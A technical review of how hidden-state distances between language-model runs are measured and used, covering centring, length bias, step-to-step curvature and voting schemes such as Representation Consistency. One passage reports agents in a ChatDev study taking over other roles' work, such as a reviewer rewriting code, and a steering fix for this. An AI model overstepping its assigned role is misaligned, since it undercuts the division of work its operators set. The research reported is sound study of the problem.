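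The reference average has to come from runs other than the ones being compared. Centring two runs on their own average always leaves them pointing in exactly opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Centring ten runs this way gives a mean similarity of about −0.11, however alike they were to begin with.

The choice of runs to average also matters. Subtracting the average of other runs on the same question removes the topic and leaves the differences between the runs. If the average covers many questions, the topic remains, so two runs on the theatre question will look similar partly because both are about seats.

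Park and colleagues corrected for anisotropy differently. For each layer, they measured the average similarity μ of random pairs of unrelated questions and rescaled every similarity s:

corrected s = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

With a μ of 0.95, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0 and one of 0.97 becomes 0.4. This correction makes scores from different models easier to compare. It never changes which of two pairs in the same layer is closer, whereas centering can. When μ is close to 1, the correction also magnifies tiny differences, so Park and colleagues plotted uncorrected values when they compared layers.

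The size of the common component also depends on the readout. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a type of language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave 0.453.

A few very large numbers in a hidden state can cause a related problem, which centering does not solve if those numbers vary between runs. Suppose that after centering, the first entry is 20 in some runs and −20 in others, while all other entries are around 1. The cosine similarity then depends almost entirely on whether the first entries have the same sign. Wang and colleagues limited extreme values by clipping each vector's entries at the 95th percentile of their absolute size before scaling the vector to length 1.

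Euclidean distance doesn't need centering, because subtracting the same vector from both points leaves their difference unchanged. In the example above, the distance is √2 before and after centering. Euclidean distance is still sensitive to large entries and has no fixed scale, so a distance of 50 could be small in one layer and large in another.

### Does cosine miss the size of a movement?

Furuya and Tanimura compared the two measures on a related task, predicting whether a single run will end in a correct answer. They measured how far the hidden state moved from each token to the next and averaged this over the run and all layers. In reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, the hidden state tended to move more in correct runs.

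They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the range over three Qwen3 models. The last column gives the AUROC of cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine score.

| Test | Euclidean movement | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
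| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.79–0.82 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.81–0.84 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.67–0.72 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.64–0.67 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.56–0.64 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.56–0.58 |

Furuya and Tanimura conclude from the low AUROCs for cosine similarity that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and much less in its direction. The low AUROCs are weak evidence for this, because cosine similarity falls as the state moves more. If it picked up the same pattern, its AUROC would be expected to fall below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.16 is as informative as one of 0.84, since reversing the sign of the score turns one into the other. With the sign reversed, cosine does slightly better than Euclidean movement on GSM8K and somewhat worse on most of the other comparisons. Size may add some information on harder problems, but cosine also picks up the signal.

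The sign of the relationship also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not a reasoning model in this sense, Euclidean movement scored 0.33 on GSM8K, so the runs that moved more were usually wrong. Anyone using such a measure needs some questions with known answers to find out whether a higher value indicates a right or wrong answer.

### Response length

Longer responses can look more alike simply because they are longer. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain this by treating each token's state as a shared vector μ plus random noise of size σ in each of d dimensions. Averaging leaves μ intact while the noise shrinks, so the average of a long text lies closer to μ. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected similarity is approximately

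1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n)), with r = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

Their simulation used vectors of 4,096 numbers, with σ = 1 and a μ of length 10, so r is about 41. The formula gives a similarity of 0.02 for two single tokens, 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.96 for two texts of 1,000, although the two share no content in any of these cases.

Real tokens are not independent draws, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Mitra and Kumar also looked for the effect in Mistral-7B, using English sentences and their German translations. The ratio of the two sentences' lengths explained 33% of the variation in cosine similarity, but less than 1% of the variation in CKA computed on matching tokens.

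Centering removes μ, which solves the problem for unrelated texts. This is only a partial fix for runs on the same question, because they also share a topic, which survives averaging just as μ does. Longer runs would therefore still look more alike than shorter ones.

Length also distorts measures of the path that a hidden state takes during a run. One such measure is directness, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last divided by the total length of the path. A path of 100 equal steps in random directions ends about 10 steps from its start, so its directness is about 0.1. A path of 400 such steps is no more disorderly, but it ends about 20 steps from its start, so its directness is about 0.05.

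Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how misleading this can be. They gave six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it, and recorded hidden states every ten tokens. The reasoning models' paths looked much less direct on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73, but harder problems also led to longer responses.

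To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts directness from the logarithm of response length, then subtracted the prediction from the measured directness. If the line predicts 0.08 for a response of a certain length and the measured directness is 0.10, the remainder is 0.02. The median correlations between difficulty and this remainder were as follows.

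| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

For programming, the correction reversed the conclusion. At a given length, reasoning models took more direct paths on harder problems. But the exact numbers depend on how the correction is made. Using one over the square root of length gave nearly the same ranking of models (a correlation of 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave an unrelated ranking (−0.003), and comparing responses within bands of similar length gave a partly reversed one (−0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems remained under all four corrections, but its size varied.

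Length can also be a useful signal. In Furuya and Tanimura's tests, shorter responses were more often correct, and token count predicted correctness on GSM8K about as well as Euclidean movement (0.82 to 0.83 for the Qwen3 models). To check that they were not just measuring length, they grouped Qwen3-4B's responses to MATH-500 by length. A version of their measure that gives more weight to the most active layers still predicted correctness within these groups. The same check works for pairs of runs. If similarity predicts agreement only when short and long responses are mixed, it is probably a measure of length.

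## What the distance captures beyond wording

Even with length and the common component under control, the distance between two runs mixes everything that hidden states encode about a text, including its topic, language and layout, the role that the prompt assigns, and perhaps the argument. Researchers can find out how much the argument contributes by keeping it fixed and varying the rest. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, built a set of texts for this purpose.

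### The same argument on 20 topics and in four languages

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote 30 logical skeletons, each a sequence of 8 to 16 formulas in which later lines follow from earlier ones. It then rewrote every skeleton as ordinary sentences on 20 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which makes 2,400 texts. The full set has 2,430, and the other 30 are probably the skeletons in their original symbols.

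One nine-step skeleton contains the lines A → B, B → C and A, from which B and then C follow. In the weather version, moisture converging over a city produces thunderclouds, which bring heavy rain. In the finance version, a firm whose earnings cover its interest three times over counts as able to pay, and banks lend to firms that can pay. The two texts share almost no vocabulary, but in both, each conclusion follows from the same earlier steps.

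Zhou and colleagues gave these texts to six open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each step, they averaged the last-layer hidden states over the step's tokens, so a nine-step text became a path of nine points. Each point also depends on the earlier steps, because the model reads them first.

### Position, velocity and curvature

They compared these paths in three ways. The position at step t is the averaged vector yₜ itself. The velocity is the change from one step to the next:

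vₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

Menger curvature measures how sharply the path bends. It takes three successive points, draws the circle that passes through them, and divides 1 by the circle's radius. If θ is the angle between the two successive velocities, this equals

curvature = 2 sin θ / ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ₋₁‖

Three points on a straight line have a curvature of 0.

These invented paths, with two numbers per hidden state, show how the measures differ.

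| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Velocities | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 10) | (4, 10) | (4, 14) | (3, 0), (0, 4) | 0.4 |
| Q | (10, 1) | (13, 1) | (13, 5) | (3, 0), (0, 4) | 0.4 |
| S | (1, 10) | (1, 14) | (4, 14) | (0, 4), (3, 0) | 0.4 |

P and S have similar positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but their velocities are at right angles at both steps. P and Q are far apart, with an average similarity of 0.41, but their velocities are identical. Grouping by plain distance would put P with S, while grouping by velocity would put P with Q.

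Curvature is 0.4 for all three, because each set of points forms a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, and the circle through its corners has a radius of 2.5. Curvature depends only on lengths and angles, so rotating the whole path doesn't change it. In principle, we can therefore compare curvature between models whose axes differ.

Velocity could reveal logic that position hides, because subtracting one state from another cancels whatever stays constant. If every state in the weather text contains the same "weather" and "English" components, neither appears in the difference between two steps. The large component that all hidden states share also cancels.

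### What the six models showed

Zhou and colleagues averaged the similarity between texts with the same skeleton, between texts on the same topic and between texts in the same language. For position and velocity they used cosine similarity. For curvature they used the correlation between the two texts' sequences of curvature values, which is 1 if both paths bend more and less at the same steps. They also shuffled the steps of each text and ran the texts through the model again. The results below are for Qwen3 0.6B.

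| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Language has by far the strongest effect on a hidden state's position, and logic may have almost none. About a quarter of the pairs with the same logical skeleton are also in the same language. If those pairs have a similarity of about 0.85, they alone contribute about 0.20 of the 0.26 average for same-skeleton pairs.

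Zhou and colleagues conclude that topic and language are the main influences on a text's position. The averages clearly support this for language, but the average for topic is only 0.04 above the average for logic. Topic may matter more within a single language. In a detailed plot of some of the texts, those on the same topic formed visible clusters.

For velocity and curvature, the order reverses. Texts with the same logic have about twice the velocity similarity of texts that share a topic or language, and about four times the curvature similarity. The other five models gave similar results, and in them texts with the same logic had velocity similarities of 0.15 to 0.19 and curvature similarities of 0.46 to 0.58.

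A small distance between two readouts mostly shows that the texts are in the same language and, to a lesser extent, about the same thing. When ten instances answer one question in English, every pair shares both, which lowers every distance without showing which instances agree. A cutoff chosen on such runs would also fail if one instance reasoned in Chinese. Changes in the readout from one step to the next seem to reflect more of the argument.

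### Do the changes really follow the logic?

A cosine similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so velocities from the same skeleton are still close to perpendicular. The difference between 0.17 and 0.08 is reliable as an average over many thousands of pairs. But someone comparing two instances has only one pair, and the averages don't show how often a pair with the same logic would have a higher similarity than a pair with different logic.

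Curvature has a wider gap, but a nine-step text has only seven curvature values to correlate. If the values were independent and normally distributed, two unrelated series of seven would have a correlation of 0.53 or more about 11% of the time.

Another limit is that the models read arguments written by GPT-5, so the paths show how a model represents someone else's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues accept this and restrict their theory to understanding. They also say that they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's output. An instance that writes its own steps may choose a poor one, go back or repeat itself, which doesn't happen in the prepared texts.

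A more serious problem is that texts with the same skeleton share surface features as well as logic. In the published example, step 3 is a general rule and step 4 is a plain fact, so the sentence shortens from 15 words to 7 in the weather version and from 17 to 6 in the finance version. Averages over longer texts lie closer to the common component, as Mitra and Kumar's formula predicts, so the two paths could turn at the same step merely because both sentences get shorter. The versions also share bracketed step numbers. For example, step 7 refers back to steps 2 and 6 with the same digits in both topics and in both English and German.

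The shuffled texts don't show that logic produces the similarity. Shuffling moves the sentence lengths, connectives and reference numbers along with the logic, so similarity would collapse whichever of them had produced it. A stricter test would keep the other three in place but change the claims so that the conclusions no longer follow. If velocity similarity stayed at 0.17, it would reflect the argument's outline rather than its validity.

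Shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the pairs with the same skeleton are in different languages. The outline of an argument, meaning which steps are rules, facts or conclusions, is also arguably part of its logic. Zhou and colleagues see their results as evidence against the view that language models only recombine surface patterns without understanding, but this larger claim needs the stricter test.

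Real runs also rarely have matching steps, whereas all versions of a skeleton have the same number of steps in the same order. Suppose an instance on path P made the same argument in fewer steps, combining its two moves into one that went straight from (1, 10) to (4, 14). Its only velocity would be (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with Q's first velocity and 0.8 with its second, down from 1 in both cases.

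### Later tests of paths

Curvature similarity may fade in longer arguments. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) measured it for arguments 6 to 11 steps deep. BERT, which reads a whole text at once, kept a stable pattern at every depth, while the pattern in Qwen, which writes text token by token, drifted markedly as the arguments got deeper.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) tested similar measures on ordinary benchmarks, but followed hidden states from layer to layer instead of from step to step. It examined whether the size, acceleration or curvature of the movement could pick out the correct answer from several candidates. Size worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, but not consistently across datasets. In Qwen2.5-14B, most of the measures beat random guessing, but none came close to the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.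 The paper tested correctness rather than shared logic and ignored the direction of movement, but its results suggest that patterns from tidy, purpose-built arguments may not carry over to everyday questions.

*Beyond Scalars* (2026) also uses curvature to judge whether a single chain of reasoning is sound. In its experiments, correct chains tended to travel farther and bend less than incorrect ones. If this pattern holds, two instances could have the same low average curvature because both reasoned well, even if they used different methods. Response length can also distort curvature comparisons, so Gjølbye and colleagues applied their length correction to curvature as well as directness.

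*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) examines whether hidden states separate logical form from content. It trained a separate encoder to turn statements into vectors that reflect their logical structure. Combining reasoning steps shifted these vectors in nearly the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between steps at different depths. The language model's own averaged last-layer states shifted less consistently. According to the study, the encoder learned the pattern during its training. A distance that reflects logic may therefore require a separately trained encoder.

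*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined ten models. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false, but both people and models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. The study found one direction in each model's hidden states for validity and another for plausibility. The closer the two directions were, the more the model's judgements of validity depended on how believable the content was. So even a measure that uses only the validity direction would partly reflect the argument's content.

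### Task format

The format of a problem also affects hidden states, even when its content stays the same. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 logic-circuit puzzles and wrote each in 15 equivalent formats. The task in every puzzle was to work out how many outputs would change if one input flipped. Both the model's performance and the features active inside it varied between formats.

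When two instances work on the same question, some of the distance between their hidden states may come from layout alone, for example if one lays out its reasoning as a table and the other writes paragraphs.

Differences in task format can also look like differences in how a model reasons. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from cases) and αNLI for abduction (looking for the best explanation). A probe trained on Qwen3-14B's hidden states distinguished the three sets with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

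The probe could have done this without any information about reasoning. The researchers took each hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. The questions also differed in vocabulary and subject, and the αNLI questions had two answer options while the others had four. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers tested only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options was not the only clue.

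Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. The accuracy of a probe trained on what remained was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

This conclusion is too strong, because the source benchmark and the reasoning label coincide in this experiment: all LogiQA questions, and only those, count as deduction. Removing whatever the source predicts therefore also removes whatever the label predicts, including any real difference in reasoning, so the drop to chance was almost guaranteed. Sahoo and colleagues call the analysis conservative and leave to future work the fairer test of removing only option count and length.

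The experiment shows that the perfect score was no evidence of distinct reasoning modes, since a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%. Comparing instances across different tasks has the same problem. If the instances cluster by benchmark, the most likely explanation is that the questions look different. A test for a difference in reasoning needs tasks with the same format, vocabulary and number of options.

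### How much of the wording remains

Hidden states also keep a good deal of the exact wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measured how much, using the correct answers to 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions. The study ran each question and answer through Llama-3.1-8B, took hidden states from layer 14, and fitted a regression to predict a vector summarizing the answer's text from the hidden state. It then tested the regression on answers left out of the fitting.

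The table gives the share of variation in the text vectors that the regression predicted (R²). It also shows how much more similar the wording was between answers with neighbouring hidden states than between randomly chosen answers, where 1 means equally similar.

| Input to the regression | R² | Similarity of neighbours' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average state over the answer | 0.191 | 3.13 |
| State at the answer's last token | 0.086 | 2.26 |
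| Output of a network that reads changes between layers | 0.007 | 1.01 |

Averaging hidden states over tokens captured what a text is about well, but it also exposed about twice as much of the wording as the last token did. The extra wording didn't help identify correct answers. A probe on the last token chose the correct answer for 68.6% of questions, and a probe on the average did 0.9 percentage points worse.

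There are two reasons for caution in taking the last row as evidence that subtraction removes surface detail. First, the changes are between one layer and the next at a single token, not between reasoning steps as in Zhou and colleagues' work. Second, the regression received the changes only after a network trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones had reduced them to 256 numbers, whereas the raw states had 4,096. The network may have discarded information about wording because its task didn't require it. A fair comparison would give the regression either raw changes and raw states, or the outputs of two networks with the same training.

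Subtraction can also discard useful information. The network that used only changes between layers chose the correct answer for 62.2% of questions, fewer than the simple probe on the last token. Adding two restricted summaries of the states themselves, which could leak almost none of the wording, raised accuracy to 74.2%. A change may mean different things depending on where it starts. In the same work, identical statements were represented in different regions of the space depending on whether the preceding context supported or contradicted them. Someone comparing instances might therefore use both the states and the changes between layers, after checking how much wording each reveals.

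### Roles and tasks

Hidden states also clearly reflect the role the prompt assigns to the model. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined four agents that pass hidden states to one another instead of messages, as in LatentMAS, while working on mathematics, science questions and programming. The hidden states alone were enough to identify an agent's type of task and its role almost perfectly, even though the agents' states contained largely the same information.

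These two findings are compatible because a probe can rely on a single number in the hidden state, while a distance depends on all of them. Suppose one number is always 1 for a planner and −1 for a critic, while a hundred others vary between −10 and 10 with the problem. A probe can identify the role perfectly from that one number, but the role hardly affects the distance. So a perfect score for roles shows that two instances *can* differ by role alone, but it doesn't show that the role accounts for most of the distance between them.

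In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ChatDev, in which copies of a model play the staff of a software company. They ran each subtask through the model with and without the role instruction, and plotted the last-token states along the two directions of greatest variation. The chief executive's role instruction moved the states consistently in one direction in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since the shift was visible along these two directions, it must have been large compared with the differences between subtasks, at least in the layers they plotted.

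Part of the shift may come from the position of the instruction. In the group's notation, the role instruction comes after the subtask. Unless both prompts end with the same fixed text, their last tokens are different words, so the hidden states at those tokens would differ regardless of what the instruction means.

The shift also affects what agents do. Agents in ChatDev sometimes take over another role's work, for example when a code reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it. The researchers averaged the shift for each role over many subtasks and added this vector to the agent's hidden states, more strongly when a probe detected that the agent was about to overstep. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks in which any agent overstepped fell from 42.67% to 7.75%. The distance between a planner and a critic therefore partly reflects a difference in what they are about to do, but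 not a difference of opinion about the problem.

In the theatre question, a solver and a critic could both conclude that 120 seats are open and still have hidden states that are far apart. Two critics could have similar hidden states even if one accepts the solution and the other rejects it. The simplest precaution is to compare only instances with the same role. When that isn't possible, one could subtract the average shift caused by each role's instruction, measured by running the same subtasks with and without it. This removes only the part of the shift that is the same for every subtask. A shift measured at the end of the prompt may also be wrong for tokens later in the reply, so it needs checking on pairs of instances known to agree.

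## Using similarity between runs to choose an answer

Self-consistency gives every run one vote. Researchers have tried to improve on it by using the distances between runs, in two opposite ways. Some trust an answer more when the runs that produced it are close together. Others take closeness as a sign that runs repeat one another, and give more weight to the run that is far from the rest.

### Representation Consistency

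The method of Jiang and colleagues, Representation Consistency, groups the responses to a question by their final answer and gives each group a score:

V = λ × consistency + (1 − λ) × frequency

Frequency is the group's share of all responses. Consistency is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of responses in the group, measured just before the answer letter. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part, and the method selects the answer with the highest V. The rationale is that a model may have no stable reason for an answer it reaches from very different internal states.

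Suppose ten responses give three different answers.

| Answer | Responses | Consistency | V at λ = 0.2 | V at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.675 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

A majority vote returns A. At λ = 0.5, B wins with a score of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675. The winner changes from A to B at a λ of about 0.29. Answer C has only one response, so it has no pairs to compare and its consistency counts as 1. Above a λ of about 0.86, C would win.

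The right λ also depends on the readout. Raw hidden states share a large common component, so the consistency of different groups might range only from 0.95 to 0.97. At λ = 0.5, that difference changes a group's score by at most 0.01, while one extra vote out of ten adds 0.05.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice question sets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MedMCQA (medical exams) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). Each model gave 6 or 12 responses per question. They tuned both λ and the layer on a separate half of the questions. For raw activations, the best λ averaged 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the model.

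They also built a version that uses only the text. A separate language model estimates how likely one response is to imply another, and the average of these estimates replaces the consistency term. The table gives the accuracy of self-consistency and each version's change from it in percentage points.

| | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 52.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
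| Text comparison | +1.06 | +0.84 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| Raw activations | +1.84 | +0.89 | +1.32 | +0.76 |
| Sparse features | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.40 | +0.89 |

These figures cover only questions where the responses gave different answers, since all the methods return the same answer when the responses agree. Llama's answers differed on about 45% of questions, so its gain of 1.84 points is roughly 0.8 points over the full set.

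The largest average gain for any model and dataset was 4 points, for Llama on CommonsenseQA with six responses. Each CommonsenseQA test had about 200 questions, so this gain is about eight questions. In some settings, the method did worse than a plain vote. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to choices of λ and layer that overfit the tuning half.

The gains probably don't come from favouring coherent reasoning. If they did, the version that compares sparse features should have gained much more than the version that compares raw activations, because similarity of sparse features matched DeepSeek-R1's judgements of coherence far more often (82% to 99% of the time, against 45% to 73%, depending on the model and dataset). But the two versions' average accuracy gains differ by at most 0.21 points.

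### Embedding-Based Agreement

Representation Consistency still needs matching answers because it starts by grouping them. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) removes this requirement so that the method can also handle tasks such as writing code or summaries.

The Embedding-Based Agreement method turns each response into a vector and groups the vectors into clusters by cosine distance. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette score, which is high when responses are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then returns the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

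In the main tests, the vectors were external embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen encoder. The table compares a response picked at random with the method's choice from 256 responses. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks scored by whether the code passes tests. The summaries are of news articles and are scored by how many words they share with a reference summary.

| Task | Llama 8B, random | Llama 8B, chosen | Qwen3-8B, random | Qwen3-8B, chosen |
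|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.0 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| News summaries | 29.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Counting answers works better than comparing embeddings when the answers can be matched exactly. On MATH-500, an ordinary vote over 256 Llama responses scored 71.9%, while embedding only the final answers scored 69.2% and embedding whole responses scored 63.9%. The vectors of whole responses probably also reflect differences in wording and method that don't affect the answer.

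Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the response nearest to the centre of all 256, without clustering. They report that this did almost as well and conclude that clustering adds little. Their figures support this for Llama, which scored 63.9% either way. But Qwen3-8B scored 85.3% with the simpler rule, less than a point above a random choice, so nearly all of its gain came from clustering.

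The response farthest from the centre was correct only 30.0% of the time for Llama and 74.7% for Qwen3-8B, so isolation is a sign that a response may be wrong. But the most unusual of 256 responses may simply be garbled or cut short, and a much simpler check might catch that too.

### Does looking inside the model add anything?

Ontalvilla and colleagues repeated their tests with the models' own hidden states, taken at the last token of each response. The table gives accuracy with 256 responses.

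| | Qwen encoder | Gemma encoder | Own hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 63.9 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, Llama 70B | 78.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 89.9 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval, Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.3 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval, Llama 70B | 80.6 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-32B | 90.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

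Hidden states usually did slightly worse than the better encoder, except with Llama 70B, where they matched it on maths and slightly beat it on code. On summaries, the differences were at most 0.3 points.

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite, with raw activations beating their text comparison by 0.05 to 0.78 points. The two results may not conflict, because each study gave one method an advantage. Jiang and colleagues compared texts with a model that estimates implication, and they say the results of this comparison depend heavily on how well the model handles long chains of reasoning. They also used questions with known answers to choose which layer's activations to compare. Ontalvilla and colleagues compared hidden states with encoders built to measure similarity in meaning, but read the hidden states at the last token, where they depend on how the response ends. A fair test would use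 the best encoder and the best hidden-state readout on the same responses. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that hidden states are better than a strong encoder for choosing answers.

Simple features of the text can also account for much of a selector's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to pick a correct response out of four. On 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the probe succeeded 34 times, while a random choice would succeed 23 times on average. A selector that used only features such as the response's length and whether it contained a final-answer line succeeded 35 times. For 26 of the 39 questions, the only incorrect response was the one without a readable answer. The study then resampled until every response had a readable answer, and the simple selector still did about as well as the probe.

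In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) tried many ways of overruling a majority vote on maths questions. Some methods, including ranking responses by their hidden states and scoring the coherence of their reasoning, often did worse than the vote. The group found real clusters in the hidden states, but these didn't indicate which answer was right.

The group got better results by asking the same model further questions about the two leading answers and switching to the runner-up only if the combined evidence favoured it. Across 6,267 attempts at questions, covering three models and three benchmarks, this corrected 78 answers and made 35 correct ones wrong. Adding a signal from hidden states brought little or no further gain unless the group tuned that signal on questions with known answers.

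Hidden states are much more useful when the correct answers to some problems are known. For *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems from each model they tested. For each solution, they subtracted the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. They then averaged these differences separately for correct and incorrect solutions to get a "success" centre and a "failure" centre.

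They judged a new solution by which centre it was closer to. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, a vote over 64 solutions was right 56.7% of the time. Restricting the vote to the 16 solutions nearest the success centre raised this to 70.0%, a gain of four problems.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a small network on the hidden states of 10,000 solutions that a program had marked as right or wrong, then weighted each vote by the network's score. On HMMT, another maths competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 65.0% to 71.7%. Weighting votes by the scores of a separate 7-billion-parameter model that grades reasoning steps gave 67.5%.

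Both methods compare a run with earlier correct runs, whereas Representation Consistency compares the current runs with each other. Hidden states carry information about correctness, but the distance between two unlabelled runs is a poor way to extract it.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, add six special tokens to the end of each response and average the tokens' last-layer hidden states into one vector. They train only the embeddings of these tokens, so that responses have similar vectors when their answers match and dissimilar vectors when they don't. The method then returns the response with the highest weighted average similarity to the others. This adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

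This closely imitates a majority vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen response belonged to the largest group 99.6% of the time on GSM8K and 93.2% of the time on a set of longer written answers. Accuracy on short answers was therefore almost the same as with self-consistency (72.3% against 72.2%). On long answers, the method had the best average score with both Llama models, but comparing word overlap did slightly better with Qwen3-8B (75.4 against 74.9). The hidden states of the ordinary end-of-text token were less reliable at finding the majority in long answers, so the training helps. But the training labels record which responses agree without recording which are correct, so the method repeats the majority vote's errors.

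### Rewarding distance instead

Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, treats high similarity between copies of a model as a problem. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B answered 100 GSM8K questions in different roles: a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Patel used an external encoder to turn each copy's reasoning into a vector, so the results concern the text, not the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between copies was 0.888. Patel calls this representational collapse and concludes that the copies mostly duplicated each other's evidence.

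Patel also reports an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3, which is meant to show how many independent directions the three vectors cover. To compute it, one stacks the vectors in a matrix and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, which measure how far the vectors extend in three perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, and then

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)).

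The effective rank is 1 if the three vectors are identical and 3 if they are at right angles and equally long. If three vectors of length 1 all have a similarity of 0.888 to each other, their singular values are about 1.67, 0.33 and 0.33, which gives an effective rank of 2.2. The effective rank therefore adds little here to the average similarity.

It is hard to tell how much duplication a similarity of 0.888 represents. All three texts in a comparison solve the same problem with the same numbers, so they would be similar even if three people had written them independently. The figure also depends on the encoder, and a second one gave 0.908 on 50 of the questions. Finding out whether the roles made any difference would require measuring the similarity of three copies with the same prompt. Patel acknowledges that the similarity of such embeddings partly reflects shared topic rather than shared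 reasoning, and advises checking whether distance correlates with disagreement about the answer.

To make use of diversity, Patel lets each copy read up to 300 characters of the others' reasoning before it gives a final answer. A weighted vote then decides, with weights

wᵢ ∝ 1 − s̄ᵢ,

where s̄ᵢ is the average similarity of copy i to the others. A copy that reasons differently from the rest thus counts for more.

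This is almost the reverse of Representation Consistency. In the example with ten responses, if any two responses with different answers have a similarity of 0.60, each response for A gets a weight of 0.36, each for B gets 0.28, and the one for C gets 0.40. The totals are 1.78 for A, 1.13 for B and 0.40 for C. Answer B loses by more than in a plain vote because its four responses are so alike.

With only three copies, however, the weights can't overturn a majority. Suppose copies 1 and 2 agree and copy 3 does not. Then

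w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 1 − s₁₂,

where s₁₂ is the similarity between copies 1 and 2. This is above zero unless their vectors point in exactly the same direction, so the two always outvote the third. The weights matter only when all three copies give different answers.

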